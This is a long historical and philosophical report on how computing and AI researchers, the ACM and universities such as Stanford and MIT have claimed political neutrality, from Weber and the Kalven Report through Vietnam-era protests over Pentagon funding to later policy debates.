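# Professed political neutrality among AI researchers and how it eroded

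## What computing researchers meant by being neutral

Professed political neutrality is a claim to stand outside politics, whether or not the speaker does so in practice. Since the 1960s, many computing and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have made that claim for their own work, their laboratories or their professional societies. Their field had close ties to the state. The US Defense Department's research agency, known as ARPA and from 1972 as DARPA, was the main early funder of American AI research, and arguments over its money and purposes began during the Vietnam War. Later disputes concerned missile defence in the 1980s, Google's work on drone footage in 2018, and Pentagon contracts and AI legislation in 2026. This report covers the neutrality of researchers and their institutions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) and *Political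 Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) address the separate subject of neutrality in chatbots' answers.

People on both sides of these disputes used "neutral" to make at least five different claims, and a researcher can give up one and keep the rest.

### Five claims under one word

The value-free ideal is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging scientific evidence. A machine learning researcher follows it by using the same customary threshold of statistical significance to compare image classifiers, whether they sort holiday photographs or identify suspects. Researchers can join political marches without violating the ideal, as long as they don't let moral or political concerns decide what the evidence shows, for instance by accepting a weak result because it helps a good cause.

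The tool argument is the claim that a technology is neutral and that only its users are responsible for what they do with it. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) quotes the standard version, from a computer scientist criticized for developing facial recognition software: "Anything can be used for good. Anything can be used for bad." Anyone who turns down a project because of what the customer would do with it has abandoned the tool argument.

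Institutional neutrality is the rule that a university, society or company takes no collective position on political questions, though its members may. In AI, the rule appears as the belief that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, should stay out of policy. Bommasani (2025) argues against this belief in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. He summarizes it as "NeurIPS is a site of science, not policy" and suspects that a sizable fraction of the conference's community holds it. An official resolution on a political question would break the rule, but a petition that thousands of attendees signed in their own names would not.

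Nonpartisanship means taking positions on policy without siding with a political party. An AI researcher who testifies for a bill on safety testing is nonpartisan if they would do so whichever party had sponsored it. Endorsing a candidate is partisan, and so is changing one's policy views to fit a party's.

People make the technical-expertise argument when they defend a public position only on technical grounds, such as that nobody can make a given system reliable. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a government panel on the computing behind a planned missile defence and sent his reasons with his resignation. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote, "My conclusions are not based on political or policy judgments." If he had also argued that the United States should not want such a system even if it worked, he would no longer have been making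 the technical-expertise argument.

Parnas had entered a public controversy, so he was not neutral in the everyday sense, but he argued only on technical grounds. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak instead separated his politics from his teaching. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he wrote open letters and joined a presidential task force on antisemitism at his university. He did not discuss any of this in class because, as Barak (2024) wrote in the *Harvard Crimson*, students took his introductory course to learn about computer science and "not my political opinions".

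### The case for neutrality

The German sociologist Max Weber defended a position like Barak's in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich on 7 November 1917. He held that stating facts and judging what things are worth are different tasks. In his view, science can establish which means will reach an end people have already chosen, but it cannot choose the end, because ultimate values conflict and no scientific method can resolve the conflict. He also wanted to keep politics out of the lecture room for a practical reason, because students had to attend a professor's course for their careers and nobody present could answer back. He thought taking a stand was "one's damned duty" at a political meeting, where opponents could reply.

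Weber made two concessions that later critics sometimes overlook. He acknowledged that some colleagues he respected thought such restraint in teaching impossible, but replied that a teacher's lapses do not disprove the duty, just as errors of fact do not disprove the duty to look for the truth. He also granted that every science presupposes that its results are worth knowing and that no science can prove this, so he never considered the choice of what to study free of values.

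Weber's rule governs a person in a particular role. The best-known rule for an institution came fifty years later from the University of Chicago. In February 1967 its president appointed a faculty committee under Harry Kalven Jr. to define the university's role in political and social action. The committee reviewed, among other matters, the university's practice on giving male students' class rank to the military draft authorities. Its *Kalven Report* (1967) starts from the purpose of a university, which is to discover and spread knowledge. Individual professors and students do the criticising, and the university shelters and supports them but "is not itself the critic". The report argues that a university cannot reach a collective view without inhibiting dissent, so it should not settle public questions by majority vote.

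The committee set up what it called a heavy presumption against collective positions, with two exceptions. A university must defend itself when society threatens its mission or its freedom of inquiry. And when it acts as a corporation, by owning property or receiving funds, an exceptional case may be so incompatible with "paramount social values" that the university has to weigh the consequences. One member, the economist George Stigler, dissented from the second exception and opposed using corporate activities to foster any moral or political value. Accepting military research money is the kind of corporate activity he and his colleagues disagreed about. The University of Chicago still counts the report among its most important policy documents.

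The Vietnam War also divided the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the main professional body for US academics. In autumn 1969 its council argued over whether to issue a statement on the Vietnam Moratorium, a nationwide protest against the war, and then asked for papers on both sides of the general question of institutional neutrality. *On Institutional Neutrality*, a pair of essays by Koster and Solberg, appeared in the association's *Bulletin* in spring 1970. The AAUP has since reissued the essays, calling the question urgent again.

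Winton Solberg, a historian at the University of Illinois, argued that neutrality follows from a university's educational work, and that its governing bodies have no special competence on disputed social issues. Official positions, he argued, would needlessly divide the faculty and set up an orthodoxy that marks dissenters as wrong or morally inferior. He considered this last danger, to academic freedom, the most basic. He also made an argument he called practical rather than principled: society will not long support a university that pronounces on questions that deeply agitate the public. He asked colleagues who accepted neutrality in normal times but not during this war what a principle is worth if it fails when people most need it.

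### The case against

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued against the value-free ideal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953). Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of scientific method, he argued, and it requires value judgments. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He set aside the familiar complaints that scientists are only human and that somebody has to choose which problems to study, since defenders of the ideal could reply that these lie outside scientific method.

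Suppose a hypothesis has probability *p*, and acting on it brings a benefit *b* if it is true and a harm *c* if it is false. Acting does more good than harm on average when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). The probability must therefore exceed one half if the harm equals the benefit, and nine tenths if the harm is nine times as large. Evidence bears on *p*, but *b* and *c* are judgements of value.

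The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted this kind of calculation but drew a different conclusion. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, pointed out that a hypothesis alone does not determine how serious a mistake about it would be. Someone inoculating children should require more certainty that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus than someone inoculating pet monkeys. Jeffrey therefore argued that scientists should assign the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this argument, objecting that to report a probability of *p* is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*.

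Jeffrey did not present his alternative as fully satisfactory, and it suits some computing work better than the rest. An evaluator who publishes how often an AI model fails a test can more or less follow his advice, but one who certifies the model as safe to release has decided how much risk is tolerable, which is the judgement Rudner described. A content analysis of machine learning papers has since examined how openly the field admits to values of any kind.

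None of this affects the tool argument, which is about machines rather than evidence. The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people. He argued that a device's design can therefore settle a political issue, and that some technologies may even require, or strongly favour, a particular political order, as some opponents of nuclear power believed of reactors. In his famous example of design, the builder Robert Moses ordered overpasses on Long Island so low that twelve-foot buses could not pass under them, which kept poor and black New Yorkers away from a public beach. Scholars have disputed that story. Winner's other main example holds up better because it does not depend on anyone's intent. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000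 and was economical only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. These effects did not require any farmer to misuse the machine, and as far as Winner knew, nobody had alleged a plot.

Donald Koster, a professor of English at Adelphi University and Solberg's opponent in the AAUP exchange, argued against institutional neutrality. He thought the line between educational and political questions had already collapsed on many campuses. In his view, a university that accepts government contracts for research on biological or chemical warfare has taken a political and moral step, and a faculty that says nothing about it may appear to condone it. He wanted faculties to be free to take positions, with dissenters able to publish their objections through the same channels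 as the majority. He also thought a faculty that believed the war was a boon should feel as obliged to say so as one that opposed it. Solberg answered that a university's entanglement with the military does not justify a second entanglement on the other side.

Koster and Solberg disagree partly about a question of fact. Koster's proposal would do little harm if a published dissent protects the minority well enough, but Solberg is right about the danger if an official majority view makes junior staff keep quiet anyway. Neither offered evidence for either claim.

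### Which claims Green's argument refutes

Ben Green, then a researcher at Harvard, brought several of these objections together for people who build systems from data. Green responds to those who say that they are "just an engineer", that taking political stances is not their job, or that modest technical improvements make the political debate unnecessary. Green argues that nobody can be neutral, because background, values and interests shape all science. Green also considers the attempt to be neutral conservative, because it keeps the status quo in place. People notice the politics of challenging existing arrangements but overlook the politics of leaving them alone. Green adds that dominant groups can pass as neutral while others' criticisms look like special pleading.

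The leading example is predictive policing, software that forecasts crime from police records. Police seldom enforce the law against wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they owe, so this large category of stealing does not come up in discussions of such software. Developers may think they are just modelling the data, but when they accept the usual definition of crime, they accept a political choice that somebody else made.

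Green's argument succeeds against the claim that technology is a neutral tool, though Winner had already made much of this case. Green adds the example of traffic engineers in the 1920s, who retimed signals so that cars could flow freely, which helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. Individual drivers did not make that decision. How much blame the engineers deserve is a separate question, and Green does not blame them entirely.

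The argument against the value-free ideal is perhaps half successful. Much of it concerns the choice of problems and the influence of culture, which Weber had conceded and Rudner had judged too weak a basis for an objection, and Green grants that it does not make every scientific finding arbitrary. Predictive policing is a harder case for the ideal. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts *recorded* crime without consulting their politics, but whether recorded crime is a fair stand-in for crime is a contested judgement, and that judgement is part of the evidence. The ideal is hard to defend where the data depend on a definition like that, but elsewhere Rudner's objection is the stronger one.

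Fisher and colleagues agree that perfect neutrality is impossible, but they draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz to argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree. So people shouldn't stop trying just because nobody fully succeeds.

Green's criticism leaves institutional neutrality mostly intact. Kalven's committee claimed that a university that takes official positions will inhibit dissent among its own members, not that a silent university has no political effect. Green, who writes mainly about what individual data scientists should do, does not address the effect on dissent. Both the committee and Green wanted political disagreement out in the open. The charge of conservatism has force against a university that keeps quiet about contracts it has signed itself, which was Koster's complaint, but much less against one that shelters loud critics of the existing order.

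Green's argument does not challenge nonpartisanship, because the 2021 version of the essay, in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, repeats that "political" does not refer to parties and candidates. Green could fairly tell Parnas that going public about missile defence was a political act, but that would not show that the software was reliable. Parnas claimed that his conclusion rested on technical grounds, and a critic has to examine those grounds to refute it.

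### Why the consequences matter

Both camps also appealed to consequences. Solberg expected the public to withdraw its support from universities that took sides, while Koster blamed students' disenchantment with their teachers partly on faculties that avoided the issues. Barak (2025), in *How About We Don't Bring Our Whole Selves to the Classroom*, extends the argument to recruitment, policy influence, and whether people trust what researchers tell them. He thinks political stances at work make it hard for people who disagree to share an employer, though he grants that a sense of inclusion helps to attract and keep talent. He also argues that academics who claim authority over policy lose trust and gain no influence.

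These outcomes matter because neutrality's defenders promise gains in them, and if the promise held, its critics would have to accept that abandoning neutrality has a real downside. Barak's evidence is thin. He cites Gallup polling in which most Republicans had high confidence in higher education a decade earlier and only 20 percent did in 2024. Trust also fell among Democrats, and the trend alone cannot show that politics in the classroom caused it. In *I Teach Computer Science, and That Is Not All*, a reply in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi puts some of the blame on elite universities that chase money and prestige. He adds that Barak, who teaches cryptography with readings from both former National Security Agency officials and crypto-anarchists, is practising fairness and balance, which is different from avoiding the subject. Surveys and experiments on scientists'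 credibility offer a better test than either man's impressions.

Bommasani's example of policy influence is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and its reports have contributed to major climate agreements. This restraint may have a drawback, since critics say the search for consensus leads the panel to play down extreme possibilities.

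Whether neutrality eroded at all is also an open question, because there was no earlier period of agreed neutrality to use as a baseline. Some of Weber's colleagues had given up on it by 1917. By the time Solberg wrote, faculties at Harvard and Columbia had taken positions on Vietnam, and the AAUP's annual meeting had passed a resolution against the war. Showing erosion requires finding people or bodies that made one of the five claims and later stopped making it or began to act against it, as when a company lobbies while still professing neutrality. Researchers may also be moving toward and away from neutrality at the same time. In 2025 Bommasani reported that AI researchers were publishing more on policy, but also that a growing number of people wanted to keep computer science apart from policy so as to appear dispassionate.

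## The Association for Computing Machinery and the Vietnam War

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, grew out of a meeting that Edmund Berkeley held with seven friends in 1947. Berkeley was an actuary who had worked on early computers at Harvard during the Second World War. He later pressed the society to concern itself with what people used computers for. His colleagues had worked out most of their arguments against him by 1958, well before American troops went to Vietnam in large numbers.

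### The committee of 1958

In January 1958 Berkeley invited readers of his magazine, *Computers and Automation*, to discuss whether scientists are responsible for the developments they produce. Longo (2013) writes in *On the Procrustean Bed* that about half of those who replied thought this was no concern of theirs. Berkeley answered them with a parable in which a stranger hires a locksmith to open a safe, blindfolds him on the way and will not say whose safe it is. The locksmith tells himself that somebody else would take the job if he refused. The safe holds a guidance device for flying weapons, which the stranger uses to threaten the world. Berkeley concluded that a locksmith must check a customer's right to the safe, and that computer scientists who design missile guidance have the same duty. Because the locksmith never touches the weapons, the parable was an attack on the tool argument.

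That June, Berkeley asked the ACM to study the question, and in September a committee of four began work. Its chairman, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, told the others he thought the society had "a purely scientific function" and that scientists should find out what computers could do "regardless of whether others might use such applications for good or ill". Because many ACM members did government work, he also worried that any list of undesirable uses would raise questions of patriotism.

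Arvid Jacobson, a mathematician at Wayne State University, wanted to keep national loyalty out of any resolution because the subject was controversial. But he also insisted that the ACM had to be an American society before it could be an international one, because computing was so closely tied to the country's defence. Berkeley, who wanted the committee to consider members abroad, could fairly have called this a political position too.

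The committee's report of November 1958 was bolder than Gorn's opening letter. It concluded that computer people could not rightly ignore their social responsibilities or hand them to someone else. The members listed cancer research and relief of city traffic as desirable applications. Their example of an undesirable one was a nuclear launch decided by radar and computer before any human could check the calculation. But they agreed that their task did not include recommending an official position for the ACM. They placed the duty on individuals and left the society uncommitted, much as the Kalven committee would do for the University of Chicago nine years later. The Council, the ACM's governing body, postponed the report in December, accepted it in March 1959 and kept the committee "on a stand-by basis".

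### Computer People for Peace

By 1969, amid protests against military research on many campuses, a group of working programmers called Computer Professionals for Peace wanted the ACM to take a stand. In October 1970 they changed "Professionals" to "People" because the old label "smacked of elitism", according to the online archive *Computer People for Peace*. *Mainframe, Interrupted* (Kagan, 2019), an interview with the former IBM programmer Joan Greenbaum, reprints their 1969 petition, which asked the ACM to adopt three positions as national policy. One opposed the war in Vietnam, the US military presence throughout the world and the subversion of other nations. The others opposed discrimination "as practiced in the computer field" and mass data banks that threatened privacy. Foreign policy was well outside the ACM's subject, but discrimination concerned its own profession, whose members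 built the data banks.

The group was small, with about 200 members according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*. In a recruiting notice titled *Computer Professionals for Peace*, Dove (1970) counted about 25 active people in Boston and named local groups in New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. The group also had some support beyond its membership. Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers, credits the New York members with 320 signatures on petitions against military uses of technology.

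Greenbaum, who sat on the steering committee, told Kagan that the group's great asset was its members' access to office Xerox machines, on which they secretly copied leaflets to hand out at ACM conventions. She recalled that the ACM people were "just dumbfounded by us", but that others said they opposed the war too and joined the mailing list.

Greenbaum described a more theatrical protest in a guest post for the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the social effects of AI. In May 1970 the group took black balloons reading "Honeywell Kills" to a computer conference in Atlantic City with an estimated 25,000 visitors, and the police escorted them off the main floor. The group chose Honeywell, a computer maker that also produced antipersonnel bombs, because war work accounted for 34 percent of its sales. The ACM had a financial reason to dislike such protests, since much of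 its income came from its share in conferences like this one.

The campaign's effect is hard to judge. Greenbaum credits pressure from computer workers for the panels on social implications at the ACM's conference that September. The panels were not enough for everyone, and in August 1970 Computers and Automation printed the statement of purpose of an "ACM Counter Conference". At one ACM meeting the group collected $470 towards bail for Clark Squire, a programmer and Black Panther whom New York prosecutors had charged with conspiracy. The ACM also pledged to investigate his case. The judge would not release him, and a jury acquitted him and his co-defendants in 1971. Asked whether all this had raised consciousness among computer workers, Greenbaum told Kagan that it had not, but that enough of them had given money.

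The group got its clearest hearing in Washington on data banks. In a 1971 booklet of recommendations for a congressional hearing, its members wrote that no technical safeguards for such data existed and that governments and companies should not exchange or sell it. They told Congress, in a statement quoted by The Outline, that they could not let the public believe they could "technically design" systems that would protect it. Their argument relied on technical expertise, as Parnas's argument about missile defence would in 1985, although they were open about their politics elsewhere.

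Some of them suffered for it professionally. Greenbaum had taken time off to organize a union of computer workers, and when she looked for work again, her interviewers were cold to her. Then a recruiter arranged to meet her at the New York Public Library and told her to act as if they were strangers. The recruiter said that the FBI was after her and that she would have to change her name, which she did. In 1973 she found a job at a new community college that was mainly hiring political activists.

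Her file, which she later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, included the menu from her wedding party, with almost everything else blacked out. The menu is good evidence that somebody was watching the group, but the evidence that the FBI kept her out of work is weaker. It rests on what the recruiter told her, and she does not know whether the cause was her politics, her fundraising for the Panthers or her union work. The group's newsletter, *Interrupt*, also printed transcripts of security-clearance hearings in which officials asked workers about their links with the group. Nothing in her account suggests that the ACM had any part in this.

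### The argument among members

The Council was also considering a milder petition. Robert Bigelow and eight co-sponsors, among them the computer scientist Herbert Grosch and the former ACM president Anthony Oettinger, wanted to revive a dormant committee on the social implications of computers. More than 100 people, including many from Computer Professionals for Peace, debated the idea in Boston on 14 May 1969. Three days later the Council voted by about 17 to 4 to prepare a working plan with the sponsors. This effort led to the Special Interest Group on Computers and Society (SIGCAS), where members could argue about politics without committing the ACM to a position. *SIGCAS in the early days* (2016), an excerpt from Janet Toland's history of these debates, credits the group with a leading role in influencing the ACM's position on social issues.

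Whether the ACM should speak for its members was harder to settle. That spring and summer, computer professionals argued in print over a draft resolution that, like the petition, combined Vietnam with privacy and hiring. William Harrison, who had worked in the field for twelve years, wrote that a programmer at the State Department was no better placed to comment on foreign policy than an electrician who worked there. He objected most to people using a professional body to lend prestige to their personal views. But he did want computer professionals to speak on data banks, dubious computer schools and questionable educational requirements for jobs.

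Vernon Maruska, an engineer from Houston, predicted that most responsible professionals would stay away from any organization that promoted left-wing causes. If the ACM adopted the resolution, he added, that would prove only that left-wing intellectuals had infiltrated it. Yet he too wanted laws to protect privacy, and complained that the resolution should have given the subject higher priority.

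Berkeley replied that knowing about computers does not make anyone an expert on other subjects, but does not oblige them to keep quiet about those subjects either. This is a fair answer to an individual deciding whether to speak, but it does not meet Harrison's objection to speaking in the name of colleagues who disagree. The petitioners could answer that the Council was already taking positions. In June 1969 it adopted a policy statement on data processing schools, as Communications of the ACM's *News* (1969) reported. The ACM was therefore not neutral on every subject, and the disagreement was about how far from computing its statements could go.

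Other scholarly societies argued over the same issue. At the American Historical Association's 1969 meeting, John Fairbank, a historian of China, warned that a resolution against the war and related proposals threatened the association's independence. The constitution of the American Political Science Association forbids it to commit its members on questions of public policy, but allows it to pass resolutions defending academic freedom.

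### Berkeley's anniversary speech

In August 1972 the ACM invited Berkeley to speak at its twenty-fifth anniversary dinner in Boston, where it was honouring him as its founder. Some members had urged the organizers to keep him off the programme. He spoke for less than seven minutes. According to Longo, he said that anyone who furthered the military use of computers should quit their job and that the use of computers in Vietnam made him ashamed of his field. He called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM had no committees to investigate whether applications of computers were good or evil. Then he accused Honeywell of "atrocity engineering". Grace Hopper, a pioneer of programming languages who had worked with Berkeley at Harvard during the war, walked out, and several prominent members followed her. Afterwards the toastmaster, Eric Weiss, asked those who remained to drink to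 the founder of the ACM.

IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley* describes those who left as employees of the companies and military agencies Berkeley had criticized, and says the ACM never publicly referred to the speech. That is slightly too strong, because the ACM's own magazine described the speech in its 1988 obituary of Berkeley. The trade paper *Computerworld* had also put the speech on its front page within weeks of the dinner. Both the IEEE biography and Longo's version depend heavily on Weiss's recollections, so they corroborate each other less than they seem to.

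The speech had no visible effect on ACM policy, and it probably confirmed the fears of people who wanted the society to stay out of politics. Berkeley's magazine, Computers and Automation, gave them more reason to worry. By 1973 it was publishing reports on the Kennedy assassinations and on President Nixon's supposed connections with organized crime. Even a programmer who opposed the war might not have wanted a professional society to follow its founder into such subjects.

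But Berkeley had a point about the ACM's silence. Firms such as Honeywell sold both computers and weapons, and many of the ACM's leading members worked for such firms or for the armed forces. The society could therefore have had reasons to stay quiet about Vietnam that had little to do with scientific restraint. Gorn had admitted this in 1958, when he mentioned how many members did government work.

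### Sammet, Grosch and Denning's rule

By the mid-1970s the dispute had moved into the ACM's elections and was now largely about human rights, including those of Soviet computer scientists. Jean Sammet, an IBM programming language specialist who was president until 1976, led the members who wanted the society to remain strictly scientific, as its charter specified. Herbert Grosch, a sponsor of the 1969 petition on social implications, led those who wanted it to be politically active. Sammet's camp still had to address political questions, and in May 1975 she wrote to members about "guidelines for deeply political/social issues", according to the list of her letters in *Jean E. Sammet*, published in Communications of the ACM.

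Denning (2022), in *Peter J. Denning, ACM President 1980*, remembers "a lot of 'dirty politics'" between the camps. In 1976 the ACM's nominating committee put up two candidates for president, Peter Denning and Carl Hammer. Grosch was outraged to be left out and ran by petition. Sammet and others pressed Denning to withdraw because they thought Hammer had the better chance of beating Grosch in a two-way race. Denning refused, with Hammer's support, because he thought withdrawing would set a bad precedent. He and Hammer then split the vote against Grosch, who won without a majority.

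Grosch's victory was therefore a poor guide to what members wanted, because most of them had voted for someone else. Denning also blames money for the bitterness. The ACM had at times been unable to meet its payroll and could not afford everything its leaders hoped to do, so the camps were fighting over its budget as well as its principles. Denning took part in these events, placed himself between the two sides, and gave this account more than forty years later. The ACM also seems to have been unsure what its members thought. Tracy and Misa's (2009) guide to archives on the society's history lists a Committee on Member Attitudes to Non-Technical Activities from 1978–79.

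Denning won the vice-presidency by petition in 1978 and served as president from 1980 to 1982. As a compromise, he proposed that the ACM enter public policy when its expertise gave it something valuable to offer, and otherwise stay out. While he was president, it produced white papers on the loss of university faculty to industry, standards for experimental computer science, and a proposed computer science network, and against proposals to restrict public research in cryptography.

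This rule replaces strict institutional neutrality with the technical-expertise argument, since the society does take collective positions. It works well in easy cases. Computer scientists as a body have no special knowledge of whether the United States should have fought in Vietnam, but they do know whether a data bank can be secured. Harrison had made much the same distinction in 1969, and several members of Computer People for Peace would have accepted half of it.

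Weapons are a harder case. In 1969 Daniel McCracken, a computer specialist from Ossining, New York, asked colleagues to sign a statement against a planned system for shooting down ballistic missiles. He called the system a pointless escalation of the arms race and a waste of money that the country needed elsewhere. He also thought the computing would fail because nobody could test it under operating conditions. He compared the missile system to an airline reservation system that is tested for five years on invented data and must then serve its first twenty real customers in seven seconds without an error. Under Denning's rule, the ACM could have published McCracken's doubts about the computing but not his other two objections.

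Under that restriction, the ACM could oppose a weapon that would not work, but not one that worked as intended. Berkeley's complaint about Honeywell concerned the second kind, since nobody at the dinner disputed that the bombs worked. Defenders of the rule can reply that engineers are no better judges of a war than other citizens, and can oppose it as citizens. This is a good argument for limiting what the society says, but it leaves open Berkeley's question about members' own jobs.

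The rule also leaves open who decides when expertise is relevant, and the society's interests can influence that decision. Two of Denning's four papers, on faculty shortages and on the network, concerned resources that computer science departments wanted. Computer scientists knew a great deal about both subjects, but they also had a stake in them. The paper on cryptography is easier to justify on older grounds. Restrictions on research threaten freedom of inquiry, which even the Kalven committee allowed a university to defend.

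The ACM's leaders stayed close to the narrow reading for some time. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy 2025) describes a public statement by computer scientists in 1984 on the reliability of the systems society depends on. In it, they rejected calls dating back to Vietnam for bodies such as the ACM to speak out against military uses of computing and research funded by the Defense Department. Members who wanted more could join Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which Finn and DuPont date to 1981. During the debates on missile defence, an article in *Communications of the ACM* reported that many computer people were still urging the society to take a more active role in legislation, because the technical issues were too complex "to handle from the sidelines".

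The ACM now has standing technology policy committees for the United States and Europe, which apply something like Denning's rule. In June 2020 the American committee called on governments and companies to suspend facial recognition wherever they could foresee harm to established human and legal rights. It cited technical evidence that the systems were biased by race, ethnicity and gender. Computer scientists can measure the systems' error rates, but the committee also had to judge whether errors of that size, falling on those people, justified a halt. Its expertise gave it much less of an advantage over anyone else on that question.

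## Pentagon money at the Stanford and MIT AI laboratories, 1962–1975

Norbert Wiener publicly refused to help anyone build missiles eleven years before Saul Gorn's committee discussed the duties of computer people. Wiener was an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a paper on controlled missiles that he had written for the government during the Second World War. Wiener replied in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, that scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". He expected guided missiles to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and to protect nobody at home.

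Wiener admitted that his refusal would change little, because the company could request the paper from the government, which owned it. He published the letter so that other scientists in the same position could decide for themselves. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also cancelled a talk in January 1947 at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

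Wiener's friend John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, feared Soviet expansion, wanted a strong American military and worked on the hydrogen bomb. A later biography of the two men presented Wiener as moral and von Neumann as immoral. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory with Pentagon money, complained in a review that the biographer relied on loaded adjectives and often assumed what he had set out to prove (McCarthy, 1984). Wiener and von Neumann disagreed about military research before ARPA began to pay for AI, and neither treated it as neutral.

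### How ARPA paid for AI

AI at MIT had military support before ARPA began funding it. In the late 1950s McCarthy and Marvin Minsky met Jerome Wiesner, who ran an MIT electronics laboratory, in a hallway and told him they wanted to start an AI project. They asked for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students, whom his laboratory had agreed to support but did not know what to do with. The money came from a joint contract with the armed services.

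The scale of Pentagon funding changed in 1962, when ARPA set up an office for computing research under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. McCarthy had just moved to Stanford, and Licklider gave him a small contract. Under Licklider's successor, Ivan Sutherland, McCarthy received a much larger contract, which paid for a computer that cost about as much as thirty years of one person's work.

In the historian William Aspray's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy recalls sending ARPA a "rather detailed proposal" and receiving a contract with only a very short statement of work. ARPA never gave him all the money he asked for, but it never told him what to leave out. "We did what we thought best," he said, though he did not think he had supported anything that was missing from his proposals.

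His Stanford colleague Edward Feigenbaum remembered even less paperwork. In Aspray's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), he calls the early proposals "more than a handshake, but little more than a handshake". ARPA did not object if he switched to a more interesting problem halfway through a year. Licklider once told him he should double his budget request. A typical grant from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian source, was then $25,000 to $35,000, while Feigenbaum's ARPA money rose in steps from about $200,000 to about $800,000. He acknowledged that outsiders thought ARPA favoured students of a few well-known professors.

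These arrangements made it easy to believe that the research had no military purpose. Minsky even claimed that defence money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. The historian Thomas Haigh reports this claim in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) and is inclined to agree that the founders of AI were not seriously serving the military. He calls them "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little of the Cold War budget on their own obsessions.

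In 1964 Licklider justified ARPA's support for AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). An agency that expects to need a technology in twenty years can leave its researchers alone for the first ten. Light supervision is therefore good evidence that McCarthy was free to choose his problems, but little evidence of why the Defense Department was paying him.

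Military influence on the laboratory's work is harder to show. *The computer got it wrong* (Searson, 2022), an undergraduate thesis that draws on McCarthy's papers at Stanford, quotes a 1968 description of the laboratory's work on robot arms and cameras. McCarthy hoped for systems that would be better than people for some purposes because they were faster, stronger, cheaper or "more expendable". Searson suggests a connection with ARPA's interest in autonomous weapons. But McCarthy remembered that when ARPA later tried to drop robotics, its officials said robots were a matter of production and "we want things that go bang".

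A researcher who objected to the Pentagon had few alternatives. When Aspray asked McCarthy which AI groups had done without ARPA funding, he could think of the University of Texas, some theorem-proving at Argonne National Laboratory, and IBM, which had ended its AI work in 1959. Feigenbaum found civilian funding because his programs analysed chemical and medical data. Over the years the National Institutes of Health gave him more than ARPA did, but each renewal took him half a year of work.

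### Stoppages, sit-ins and McCarthy's reply

The Vietnam War made this comfortable arrangement a public issue. The best-known protest at MIT began as dinner-table talk among physics graduate students in the autumn of 1968. They wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war was over, then settled on stopping for one day. Professors joined them and rewrote their statement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a new group at MIT, sponsored talks and panels on 3 and 4 March 1969. The subjects included missile defence, biological and chemical weapons, and the university's relations with the government.

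Murray Eden, one of the professors, writes in the introduction to Allen's *March 4* (1970), the published record of the talks, that until very recently the MIT faculty as a body had preferred to avoid formal discussion of anything overtly political. By his account, the students thought many professors were timid liberals who would not risk their standing, while the professors saw "little gain and great peril to MIT" in dividing the institute over such emotional subjects. Solberg made a similar argument for neutrality a year later.

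The students still wanted universities to serve government purposes. When President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, said that universities should help the Defense Department in one way or another, the students drafted an open letter asking him for closer ties with the departments of health, housing and transportation instead. Wiesner, by now MIT's provost and a longtime advocate of arms control, doubted that a one-day stoppage would be very effective and asked for continuing work on disarmament. Eden conceded that halting basic research would have little economic effect, since the industries that supplied the war would carry on.

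Protesters also came to Technology Square, the complex near campus that housed Minsky's AI laboratory. The laboratory's programmers ended up working behind locked doors and barricades. Even so, a "very determined solipsism reigned" among them, according to the journalist Steven Levy, whom Haigh quotes.

Stanford's March 4 was milder, according to Leslie (1993) in *The Cold War and American Science*, but protest escalated the following month. On 9 April students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified military work, for nine days and opened a child care centre and a bookshop inside. On 24 April the academic senate adopted guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus. Engineers had argued since 1966 that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to take classified contracts. This was a reasonable appeal to institutional neutrality, because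 a ban meant the university was deciding the matter for individuals. The university's defenders had an equally good reply, that results colleagues are not allowed to read are hard to reconcile with open inquiry.

The decision led twenty-five members of one electronics laboratory to leave for the Stanford Research Institute, which the university was about to sell, and they took $800,000 in contracts with them. But the guidelines restricted secrecy and still allowed unclassified military research. In early 1971, nearly two years after the decision, Stanford's faculty still held 111 contracts with the Defense Department.

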